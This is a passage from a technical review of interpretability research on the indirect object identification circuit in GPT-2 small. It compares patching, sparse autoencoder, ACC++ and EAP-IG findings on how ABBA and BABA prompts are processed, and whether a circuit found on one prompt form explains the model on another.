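If the position signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, a single direction in the residual stream could hold it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for such a direction in GPT-2 small. They looked at the END position just after layer 8, after the S-inhibition heads write their output and before the name movers read it.

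To test a direction, they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the opening names. If *x* is the residual stream on the original prompt, *x*′ is the stream on the swapped prompt, and *v* is a direction of length one, the patched stream is

*x* + (*v*·*x*′ − *v*·*x*) *v*.

This changes how far the stream extends along *v* and leaves everything else alone.

They found *v* in two ways. First, they optimised it so that patching along it had the largest possible effect on the answer. Second, they used the gradient of the name movers' attention scores to calculate which direction most changes these heads' attention to one name relative to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write along the optimised direction, as expected if it carries the position signal.

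The table shows how much patching lowered the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value. A drop of more than 100% means that, on average, the wrong name has a higher logit than the correct one.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Model predicted the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
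| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Patching the whole stream has about the same effect as the IO–S1 swap in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which lowered the logit difference by 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99. Most of the information about name order therefore seems to pass through the S-inhibition heads. The optimised direction has an even larger effect, 140.7%, probably because the search selected it for its effect on the answer. That figure therefore doesn't measure how much the position signal normally contributes.

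The MLP results show that this kind of search can find a misleading direction. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly helps the model, yet replacing it along one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues showed that this direction combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between ABBA and BABA prompts, but the MLP's output matrix discards it, so it can't affect the answer. The other part can affect the answer but hardly differs between the two orders. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which creates a route that the model doesn't normally use. When they removed the part that the output matrix discards, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the residual stream, a similar check reduced the effect of the optimised direction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

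Because of this risk, Merullo and colleagues checked their components with the same kind of patching. Patching the components that connect the S-inhibition heads to head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 97.5% and changed 35% of the answers. This is close to the result for the gradient direction, even though they had identified the components from the model's weights.

### How the name movers use name and position

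A name mover first has to distinguish names from other words. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied singular value decomposition to the W_QK matrix, which determines where a head attends, of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small. One component separates names from words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds strongly to names, often more to the first mention than to later ones. In one example, "Kevin" scored 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 when repeated. This could draw attention towards the opening names and away from S2, but it doesn't explain how the head chooses between the two opening names. Ahmad and colleagues did not test the token and position signals separately.

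Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did separate names from positions, again in GPT-2 small. They approximated each activation in the circuit as a sum:

activation ≈ average + vector for IO + vector for S + vector for name order.

To get the vector for "S is John", for example, they averaged the activation over all prompts in which John is the repeated name, then subtracted the overall average. They could then change one property by subtracting its vector and adding another. On more than 80% of prompts, the edited model gave the same answer as when they patched in the activation from a real prompt with that change. This is good evidence for the name-order vectors but weaker evidence for the repeated-name vectors, because there the model usually gave the same answer even with the activation unedited.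 That would be expected if the token signal alone is rarely strong enough to change the answer.

They also tried a more flexible version that gave each name one vector for first place and another for second place. It reconstructed the activations in nearly the same way as the simpler version, and moving a name between places changed its vector in roughly the same direction as the general name-order vector. Name and position therefore seem to be largely separate in the activations, which fits the additive formula for the logit difference.

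The name movers don't all use this information in the same way. Writing a head's query and key as sums of this kind shows how much each pair of vectors contributes to its attention score. In head 10.0, the repeated name in the query lowers attention to S1, and the indirect object's name in the query lowers attention to IO. Because the head suppresses both names, Makelov and colleagues conclude that it effectively chooses between them by position alone. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 don't suppress IO in this way. They run one layer earlier and have already written "Mary" at END by the time head 10.0 forms its query.

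In the same study, Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the circuit's heads. The features suggest that duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 carry little besides the repeated name, while 3.0 also carries its position. The name movers' keys contain features that mark a name as first or second, sometimes combined with a particular name. A query containing the position signal could therefore match the key of one of the two names by its place, which again suggests that the signal represents order.

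The autoencoders learned mostly position features from the name movers' queries, but they may have missed information about which name is repeated. In head 10.0's query, they learned a feature for almost every IO name but for at most 22 of the repeated names, although removing the information about either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter than those for the IO names, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the IO vectors, the autoencoders learned features for more of the repeated names.

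The autoencoders also split name order, which has only two values, into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning in common. This splitting may come from the autoencoders rather than from GPT-2 small using different position signals for different prompts, since Makelov and colleagues found similar splitting in artificial data made of just two clusters.

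## Do ABBA and BABA prompts run through the same heads and signals?

GPT-2 small uses mostly the same attention heads for ABBA and BABA prompts, but some of those heads carry different signals. Wang and colleagues reversed the model's answer by inserting S-inhibition output from prompts in one order into prompts in the other, but this did not show what the signals contain. Two later studies examined the signals, one by comparing a single pair of prompts in detail and the other by tracing a separate circuit for each of about 3,000 prompts.

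### One prompt in each order

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same prompt with its first two names swapped.

Ge and colleagues traced features instead of whole heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the word embeddings and on the output of every attention layer, so that each output becomes a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of 24,576. An MLP is non-linear, so the effect of one input feature depends on all the others. They therefore replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input and whose hidden units serve as features. With the attention weights fixed, each active feature's activation is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus contributions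 from position and from what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

This makes it possible to work backwards from the logit of "Mary". A feature's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. Ge and colleagues dropped each feature whose score fell below a threshold as soon as they reached it, so that it did not contribute to the scores of earlier features. They then explained the important attention weights separately, by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key.

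The features came from the same heads for both prompts. Name mover features came from heads 9.6 and 9.9, induction features from 5.5 and 6.9, features that act like S-inhibition from 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, and features that record the previous token from 2.2, 3.2 and 4.1. All of these heads except 7.6, 3.2 and 4.1 belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit.

The features that represent the order of the names were different:

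| Token | ABBA (Mary and John ... John) | BABA (John and Mary ... John) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | First mention of an important person or thing | Second half of an "A and B" pair |
| Token after the first "John" | An "A and B" pair has just ended | The word "and", with "John" before it |
| Second "John" | The earlier "John" came at the end of a pair | The earlier "John" came just before "and" |
| "to" at the end | Look for an important first mention | Look for the name after "and" |

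In the BABA prompt, the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "and", the token after the first "John", and copy that token's identity. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it becomes a query for the name after "and". "Mary" has a matching key, so the name movers attend to it.

In the ABBA prompt, that query would match "John", but the repetition of "John" suppresses the query. The name movers instead match a central-entity feature, which GPT-4 described as marking people or objects likely to be an article's main topic.

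Ge and colleagues write that the two circuits consist of "completely different SAE features", but their feature lists for the two prompts overlap. Both lists include the features for the words "John", "and" and "Mary", the feature for a token that follows "John", and a feature that activates on prepositions and verbs that a name or object is likely to follow.

The evidence is also narrow, because they compared only one pair of prompts. They called their illustration of the differences non-rigorous and warned that the analysis might not generalise to other inputs. They also removed the autoencoders' errors from the graph, because nobody can interpret them. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the autoencoders capture only 79% and 80% of the variance in the attention output, so the table could be missing some features.

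### Why the two orders are not mirror images

In a BABA prompt, "Mary" comes after "John and", so the residual stream at "Mary" can record that this name completes a pair. In an ABBA prompt, "Mary" comes before "and John". Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, the residual stream at "Mary" can then mark it as the first name so far, but not as the first half of a pair.

This is a good reason to expect the model to handle the two orders differently. The second name can always carry a label marking that it follows "and", which identifies the right answer in BABA prompts and the wrong one in ABBA prompts. The first name has no equivalent label, so in ABBA prompts the model has to select it by some weaker property or avoid the second name. As Ge and colleagues point out, a central-entity feature would also match any other important name earlier in the text.

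Their account also suggests how the induction heads signal the position of S1, which Wang and colleagues had not established. The token after S1 differs between the two orders, so a head that copies information from that token also copies information about the order of the names.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports this with separately trained autoencoders. Two features in the output of layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, fire on a repeated token or name whose earlier copy came just before "and". A handful of feature pairs explained the attention score along the path from the induction layers through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. On ABBA prompts, the S-inhibition heads convert the information that the repeated name first appeared after "and" into a signal not to attend to the name after "and". On BABA prompts, they convert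 the information that it first appeared before "and" into a signal to attend to the name after "and".

On BABA prompts, the S-inhibition heads can therefore promote IO directly instead of inhibiting S. The effect on the answer is similar, because more attention to "Mary" leaves less for "John".

If this account is right, the position signal depends on a particular word. All 15 of the original templates join the names with "and", so they can't show whether the signal would persist with a different connective.

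### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders on far more prompts in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, refines an earlier one called attention-causal communication. It runs the model only once per prompt and doesn't need a second prompt to patch from or an autoencoder.

ACC++ explains why a head attends where it does. Take head 9.9 at the last token, attending to "Mary". Singular value decomposition splits its W_QK matrix into 64 channels. Each channel has a direction *u* that it reads on the query side, a direction *v* that it reads on the key side, and a strength σ. Before softmax and a constant scaling, the attention score is

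score = sum over channels of σ (*x*(END)·*u*) (*v*·*x*(Mary)).

A channel raises the score when the two tokens' readings have the same sign, and lowers it when they have opposite signs. (GPT-2 also adds constant bias terms, which Franco and colleagues fold into the two token states.)

Because the residual stream is a sum, each reading can be divided among the parts of the model that produced it. A candidate signal is what one part, such as head 8.6, writes in one channel of head 9.9. A head in layer 9 has 108 heads and 9 MLPs before it, as well as the embeddings, which gives about 7,500 candidates on the query side alone. ACC++ then works as follows:

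1. Start with the parts of the model that directly raise the logit of the right name, and take one head among them together with the token it attends to.
2. List all the candidate signals on the query side, and separately all those on the key side.
3. Give each candidate credit for its contribution to the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidate with the most credit, then the next, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
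5. Record the removed candidates as edges of the circuit. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote them, until no earlier attention remains to explain.

The credit in the third step has to allow for competition between tokens, because a head can attend to "Mary" either because her score is high or because every other score is low. Franco and colleagues use integrated gradients, which scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way:

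credit = ∫₀¹ *p*(Mary) [*c*(Mary) − Σ *p*(*j*) *c*(*j*)] d*t*.

Here *c*(*j*) is what the candidate adds to the score of token *j*, and *p*(*j*) is the attention weight on that token when all the scores are multiplied by *t*. A candidate gets credit if it adds more to the score of "Mary" than it adds on average across all the tokens, weighted by *p*(*j*). It can therefore get credit for lowering the score of "John" without changing the score of "Mary".

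The threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available, which is 2.5 times the attention each token would get if the head spread it evenly. For a prompt of 14 tokens, this is about 0.18. The name movers' average attention to IO is 0.59, so ACC++ would have to cut it by more than two thirds to bring it below the threshold.

In tests on an earlier set of IOI prompts, removing or amplifying the selected signals changed the models' performance substantially, and much more than doing the same to random signals. Most signals used only one channel.

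The edges in ACC++ circuits explain where heads attend, but not what they copy. ACC++ includes a connection through values, such as the one from duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads, only if it also affects attention. Its edges are therefore not the same kind as those found by path patching.

### How to measure the difference between two circuits

Franco and colleagues used the 15 original templates in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, or 3,000 in total. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and left out the rest. At the 0.7% error rate that Wang and colleagues measured, this would exclude about 20 prompts, too few to affect the overall pattern. But without those prompts, the traces can't show whether GPT-2 small takes a different route when it makes a mistake.

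They treated each circuit as a set and compared sets by Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (number of shared items) / (number of distinct items in either set).

Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with nothing in common have a distance of 1. The items can be heads and MLPs, edges, or edges together with the channels they use. The following example, with invented edges and channel numbers, shows why the choice matters:

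| Edge | Prompt P (ABBA) | Prompt Q (ABBA) | Prompt R (BABA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 8.6 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 |
| 8.6 to 9.9 | Channel 2 | Channel 2 | Channel 7 |
| 8.10 to 9.9 | Channel 2 | Channel 4 | Channel 7 |

All three prompts use the same heads and edges, so the head and edge distances are both 0. When channels are included, P and Q share two of four distinct items, for a distance of 0.5. R shares one of five distinct items with each of them, for a distance of 0.8.

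Hierarchical clustering then joins the closest circuits first and keeps merging the groups with the smallest average distance between their members. In the example, it joins P and Q at 0.5 and adds R at 0.8. The procedure doesn't use the ABBA and BABA labels, so if its groups match them, the circuits must differ between the two name orders.

### GPT-2 small's circuits divide by name order

In GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered into two clearly separated families, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. The separation was weakest when Franco and colleagues compared only heads and MLPs, sharper when they added edges, and sharpest when they also added channels. They conclude that the model may use much the same heads and MLPs for different templates but connect them differently and send different signals through them.

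The same templates gave a different result in Pythia-160M, which is similar to GPT-2 small in size and architecture. Its circuits grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a division between ABBA and BABA. The larger Gemma-2 2B weakly tended to separate the two orders and showed no clear grouping by wording. The division by name order is therefore a property of GPT-2 small and does not follow from the task or from tokens attending only backwards, since all three models share both.

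The contrast looks less sharp in the average distances than in the clusters. Here, each average is divided by the model's average distance over all pairs of prompts, so a value below 1 means that prompts within the group have more similar circuits than prompts in general.

| Pairs of prompts with the same | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name order (ABBA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
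| Name order (BABA) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Template, average of all 15 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Template, most similar of the 15 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

If half the prompts are in each order, the GPT-2 figures give a value of about 1.03 for pairs of circuits from different orders. Circuits from the same order are therefore only about 6% closer than circuits from different orders. Circuits from the same template are about 7% closer than circuits from different templates, even though half of the same-template pairs differ in name order.

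The clusters are good evidence that name order consistently affects GPT-2 small's circuits, but the effect could be small. If nearly every BABA circuit contains a few edges that ABBA circuits lack, clustering can separate the two orders almost perfectly, even if most of each circuit varies for other reasons. The clusters don't show that wording has no effect, and the averages suggest that it has some.

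The effect varies by template. Template 4 scores 0.99, so its circuits are hardly more alike than any others, while Templates 7, 15 and 14 score 0.85, 0.86 and 0.89. The numbering matches Wang and colleagues' list for the two templates that Franco and colleagues describe. If it matches for the rest, Templates 14 and 15 have the most unusual openings: "The store John and Mary went to had a drink" and "Friends John and Mary found a drink at the store".

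Prompts can also cluster by wording without using different algorithms. Franco and colleagues examined two neighbouring Pythia templates, one with people "working at" a place and one with people "commuting to" it. Most signals matched almost one to one, often in the same head. The main difference was that the "commuting" prompt contains the word "to" twice, and Pythia's head 4.5 additionally marks the final "to" as the one that introduces a noun phrase. A small adjustment like this, repeated on every prompt from a template, may be enough to form a cluster.

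### Which signals the two orders share

To compare signals, Franco and colleagues chose one representative circuit for each order, the one with the smallest average distance to the other circuits in its group. The ABBA representative comes from the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the BABA representative from "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

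For each head in a representative, they added up all the incoming signals on the query side and scaled the sum to length one, then did the same on the key side. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Three patterns appeared:

- Head 5.9, one of Wang and colleagues' induction heads, receives almost the same signals in both orders.
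- Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receives nearly the same query signals as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit, so different heads can fill a similar role.
- Name mover 9.9 appears in both circuits, but its incoming signals have a negative cosine similarity.

A list of important heads would not show this difference, because head 9.9 copies the right name in both orders.

Choosing a representative avoids averaging different circuits together, but it reduces each order to one prompt. Besides order, the two prompts differ in their names, places and objects, and one is a single sentence that begins with "While" whereas the other is two sentences that begin with "Then". Some of the difference in signals could therefore come from the wording. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping only the two names, but they use a single pair. Each study makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, and they agree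 most closely about BABA prompts.

### How head 9.9 finds the right name

Franco and colleagues wrote short descriptions of the signals in the two representative circuits. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token. Head 9.9 matches the feature across the two positions, attends to "Kelly" and copies the name. This agrees with both autoencoder studies, in which the BABA query matches the name after "and".

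The feature is not specific to people's names. In ordinary text, the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 is strongest on passages such as code that sets one variable to *x* and the next to *y*, or a biology paper that mentions IRS-1 and IRS-2. GPT-2 small seems to use a general ability to track paired lists.

In ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so it can't have the "second item" label. The signals that lead head 9.9 to attend to "Justin" have vaguer descriptions. Heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 supply features for structural or sequence-completing tokens, and head 8.6 writes a feature for tokens that repeat or mirror something earlier in a parallel structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has at least two ways of recognising parallel structure, one that picks out the second item of a pair and one that matches items between lists more generally.

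Both orders also use a proper-noun signal. MLPs 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark the right name as a proper noun, and a matching feature at the last token raises attention to it. In the ABBA circuit, this match helps heads 9.9 and 10.0. The BABA circuit uses it in a similar way, and the heads that write the "second item" feature also read the proper-noun signal from MLP 0. The match distinguishes names from words such as "house" or "gave", but it doesn't determine which of the two names is right.

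### How reliable are the descriptions?

Language models wrote these descriptions, and the tests of their quality apply to them only indirectly. In the main pipeline, a version of DeepSeek-R1 proposed a description of each signal from the 40 text passages where it was strongest. A second model, Gemma 3, then judged whether the description fitted each of 40 passages, 20 strong examples and 20 random ones.

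A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often on the strong examples than on the random ones, with the expected share of false positives limited to 5%. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

This is a low standard. The median accuracy for GPT-2 small was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. The median recall was 0.85 and the median precision 0.68. A description with that recall and precision would fit 17 of the 20 strong examples but also 8 of the 20 random ones. Many descriptions that pass must be broad enough to fit much unrelated text, and "structural or sequence-completing token" sounds like one of them.

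The 63% also doesn't apply directly to the comparison of ABBA and BABA. Franco and colleagues used a different model for that comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, because they wanted the best available descriptions for a few prompts. They did not run its descriptions through the scored pipeline. The published diagrams show a selection of the signals they considered most important.

The traces don't depend on these descriptions, since a language model had no part in finding the edges, the clusters or the negative cosine similarity at head 9.9. If every description were wrong, the two orders would still have different circuits by Franco and colleagues' measure, but we would know less about how they differ.

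### Two mechanisms, or one signal with its sign reversed?

The negative cosine similarity at head 9.9 may arise because ABBA and BABA prompts use the same heads and channel with opposite signs, a simpler explanation than two ways of recognising parallel structure. Suppose the key-side signal in that channel marks a name as second in a pair. A positive query signal would then raise attention to the second name, as BABA prompts require, and a negative one would lower it, as ABBA prompts require.

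The component of head 8.10 that Merullo and colleagues scaled behaves this way, since its sign determined which of the two names head 9.9 avoided. Random heads did not have this effect. Makelov and colleagues likewise reversed many of the model's answers by patching a single direction at the last token. The "attend" and "don't attend" signals in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also fit this explanation, since both concern the name after "and".

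The descriptions would not reveal a reversed sign. To find example passages for a signal, Franco and colleagues rank pairs of tokens by

(*x*(query token)·*p*) (*r*·*x*(key token)),

where *p* is the signal's direction and *r* is the direction on the key side that best matches it. Reversing *p* also reverses *r*, and the two minus signs cancel. A signal and its exact opposite therefore retrieve the same passages. The feature that head 8.6 writes has a different description in each order, but both descriptions mention parallel structures, so they could be two accounts of one channel.

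The method of description may also suit ABBA prompts less well. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that it favours signals that directly support attending to a token and can miss those that suppress a competing token. If the ABBA circuit works largely by suppressing the second name, the descriptions would omit much of the mechanism and make the rest look vague.

ABBA and BABA circuits must differ in some of their edges or channels, as well as in the sign of their signals. The clustering is based on which channels each edge uses, regardless of the signal's sign, so two circuits that differed only in sign would have a distance of 0, but ABBA and BABA circuits still separate. The keys must differ too, because "Mary" can have the "second item" label in only one of the two orders.

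The most likely account combines the two explanations, with a signal about the second name that changes sign with name order and some additional features that help the model select the first name in ABBA prompts. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by tracing pairs of prompts that differ only in name order and comparing the channel and sign of every signal that reaches head 9.9.

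## Does a circuit found on one form of prompt explain the model on another?

In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on one form of prompt often explains the model on a second form, even when the second form's circuit doesn't explain it on the first. Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of prompt forms. In six pairs, including ABBA and BABA, only one of the two circuits worked on the other form's prompts. In the seventh, neither did.

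A transfer test measures whether the edges sufficient for one form of prompt are also sufficient for another. The traces showed that ABBA and BABA circuits differ in their edges and channels, but these differences may not affect the model's answer.

### Scoring the edges

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Ablating each edge on every prompt is slow, so Rai and colleagues mainly used the faster edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

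The method compares each prompt with a corrupted version, which for IOI has a third name at S2, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Neither opening name is repeated, so the prompt gives little basis for predicting one over the other.

An older method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates how much the loss would rise if an edge from *u* to *v* carried its corrupted value:

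score = (*z*′ − *z*) · (gradient of the loss with respect to *v*'s input).

Here *z* is *u*'s output on the original prompt, *z*′ is its output on the corrupted one, and the loss is the negative logit difference. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly. If the loss is flat near the original prompt, an edge can score close to zero even though replacing its whole value would change the answer.

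EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over *m* blends of the two prompts:

score = (*z*′ − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σ gradient at *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′), for *k* = 1 to *m*.

Hanna and colleagues used five blends of the prompts' token embeddings, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way from the corrupted prompt, *x*′, to the original, *x*.

Rai and colleagues built one circuit for each form of prompt by averaging each edge's score over all the prompts and keeping the top 5% of edges, about 1,625. They then ran the model with all other edges set to their corrupted values. They measured faithfulness by the normalised ratio, with the model's score on the corrupted prompts as the baseline.

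This choice of corrupted prompt limits what the circuits can contain. The two prompts are identical up to S2, and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so every activation before S2 is identical too. The method therefore assigns no importance to anything edges carry there. The circuits omit what the previous token heads do at S1+1 and the features that mark "Mary" as first or second. They cover only how the model detects and uses the repetition from S2 onwards.

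The edges also have no token position. An edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6 counts as the same edge wherever in the prompt the model uses it. This makes ABBA and BABA circuits directly comparable, but it may also make them look more alike than they are. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores edges separately at each position and has to treat ABBA and BABA as two datasets, because they swap the positions of IO and S1.

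### The transfer test

Rai and colleagues used the six forms on which they had measured accuracy, plus a pooled set of ABBA and BABA prompts. They found a circuit for each form from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They compared only forms that they considered to differ in one respect, such as word order or the number of people.

A circuit found on one form of prompt transfers to another if it is about as faithful there as the other form's own circuit. The transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two forms' noise floors. To measure these floors, each form's own circuit was scored on 2,000 pairs of random resamples of that form's 200 test prompts. The floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores in each pair. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the floors range from 0.031 to 0.096.

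In the table, the number in brackets is the score of the tested form's own circuit.

| Forms A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA and BABA | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.55 (0.59) | BABA to ABBA |
| ABBA and passive | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.35 (0.59) | ABBA to passive |
| BABA and passive | 0.85 (0.52) | 0.72 (0.85) | BABA to passive |
| Pooled and three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.73) | Three people to pooled |
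| Pooled and extra sentence | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.55 (0.73) | Pooled to extra sentence |
| Three people and extra sentence | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.37 (0.56) | Three people to extra sentence |
| Pooled and letter labels | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) | Neither |

The first row shows a weakness of the test, which can give opposite results for nearly equal scores. The ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, which counts as a failure because BABA's own circuit scores 0.85. The BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, which counts as a success because ABBA's own circuit scores only 0.59. The BABA circuit still leaves nearly half of the model's behaviour on ABBA prompts unexplained.

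Several of the other circuits are also poor standards for comparison. The BABA circuit scores 0.85 on passive prompts and 0.89 on prompts with the extra sentence, while the circuits found on those forms score 0.52 and 0.56. All the circuits are the same size, so GPT-2 small must contain better circuits for these forms than the ones EAP-IG found. Hanna and colleagues had already seen this problem on IOI in GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits they chose by ablating edges directly soon exceeded 0.8.

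### Direct ablation gives a clearer result

Rai and colleagues also ablated edges directly in GPT-2 small, a method that was too slow for the larger models. Each row below is a circuit, and each column is a form of prompt they tested it on.

| Circuit found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| ABBA and BABA pooled | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
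| Passive | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The BABA circuit works on both word orders, but the ABBA circuit recovers only about half of the model's behaviour on BABA prompts. A weak standard can't explain this asymmetry, because each circuit now scores at least 0.87 on the form of prompt it was found on.

Two other results also hold. The three-person circuit works on the pooled prompts, scoring 0.95, but the pooled circuit scores only 0.77 on three-person prompts, where the three-person circuit scores 1.06. The circuits for names and letter labels again fail on each other's prompts, scoring 0.62 and 0.65.

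The remaining results depend on the method. ABBA and passive circuits now fail on each other's prompts, with shortfalls of 0.42 and 0.26. BABA and passive circuits almost transfer both ways, as do the pooled and extra-sentence circuits. There is no direct-ablation result for three people and the extra sentence. The passive circuit works much better on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, which is odd because the published example of a passive prompt names Mary first, as ABBA does. The full passive set may mix the two orders.

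The difference between ABBA and BABA is larger in GPT-2 small than in the two bigger models that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each order's circuit, when tested on the other order's prompts, scores within 0.04 of the circuit found on those prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ABBA circuit scores 0.14 lower than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts, compared with 0.33 lower in GPT-2 small, and the BABA circuit scores higher than the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts.

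### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues give two explanations for one-way transfer. The first is that one mechanism may contain the other. If ABBA prompts need edges *a* and *b*, and BABA prompts need *a*, *b* and *c*, the BABA circuit works on both forms, but the ABBA circuit doesn't work on BABA prompts because it lacks *c*.

Alternatively, the mechanisms may partly overlap. Suppose the ABBA circuit consists of *a*, *b* and *d*, where *d* contributes little. The BABA circuit lacks *d* but still works on ABBA prompts, while the ABBA circuit lacks *c* and fails on BABA prompts. The scores are the same in both cases, so a transfer test can't distinguish them.

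The pooled circuit suggests that one-way transfer can also depend on edges that the original form barely needs. With direct ablation, the pooled and BABA circuits do about equally well on BABA prompts (0.95 and 0.94), but on ABBA prompts the pooled circuit scores 0.57 and the BABA circuit scores 0.93. The BABA circuit must therefore include edges, or combinations of edges, that matter a great deal for ABBA prompts but aren't needed for BABA prompts. A fixed budget of 1,625 edges leaves room for these, so the BABA circuit can cover ABBA prompts even if the mechanism for BABA doesn't contain the one for ABBA.

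The tracing studies suggested that ABBA prompts need additional features to select the first name. In the transfer test, the ABBA circuit was the less general of the two, even though the additional features might be expected to make it more general. The two findings are compatible if these features are mostly on the opening names, which come before S2, where the transfer test can't detect them.

Hanna and colleagues found similar asymmetries between different tasks in GPT-2 small. One task is to name the category a word belongs to, and another is to name the country a capital city belongs to. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. They attributed this to the category circuit being much larger. Size can't explain the IOI results, because Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same number of edges.

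Overlap between two circuits does not reliably predict transfer either. The category and capitals circuits shared 58% of their combined nodes. Two circuits for other tasks shared 64% and transferred well in both directions. Hanna and colleagues concluded that overlap predicts whether circuits transfer only when it is very low or very high.

Most of the IOI circuits overlap moderately. For GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.57 when they varied word order or voice, and 0.54 when they added a person or a sentence. For comparison, they report 0.58 for circuits found on separate halves of one form's prompts, and 0.026 for random sets of edges. Changing the form of the prompt therefore seems to change which edges are in the circuit little more than choosing different prompts of the same form does. The large failures of transfer must come from a minority of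 edges, or from how the edges interact.

### Names and letter labels

Rai and colleagues consider failure in both directions the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, only the pair of names and letter labels fails in both directions. With EAP-IG, the shortfalls are 0.27 and 0.127, well above the noise floor of 0.04. The two circuits also have the lowest overlap, 0.30. The same pair fails in both directions in Qwen and Llama.

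However, the letter prompts change more than the names. In "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", the word "Person" comes before every label and again at the end. An induction head at the last token could attend to the tokens that followed "Person" earlier, which are X and Y. The original prompts end with "to", so an induction head could not find the names this way. GPT-2 small may use a different mechanism on the letter prompts, but the reason could be the repeated word rather than the switch from names to letters.

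The failure also depends partly on which name circuit is compared with the letter circuit. Rai and colleagues used the pooled circuit, which scores 0.56 on letter prompts. The BABA circuit scores 0.77 on the same prompts, only 0.06 below the letter circuit, and the published example of a letter prompt is in BABA order. The letter circuit does poorly on BABA prompts, scoring 0.62 against 0.85, so the results look more like one-way transfer than complete separation.

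### One circuit can combine two mechanisms

A single circuit can be faithful to a varied dataset even if it combines several mechanisms, as the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama showed. The table gives the scores for the mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, IOI and continuing a repeated list of names. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges.

| EAP-IG circuit found on | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on lists |
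|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

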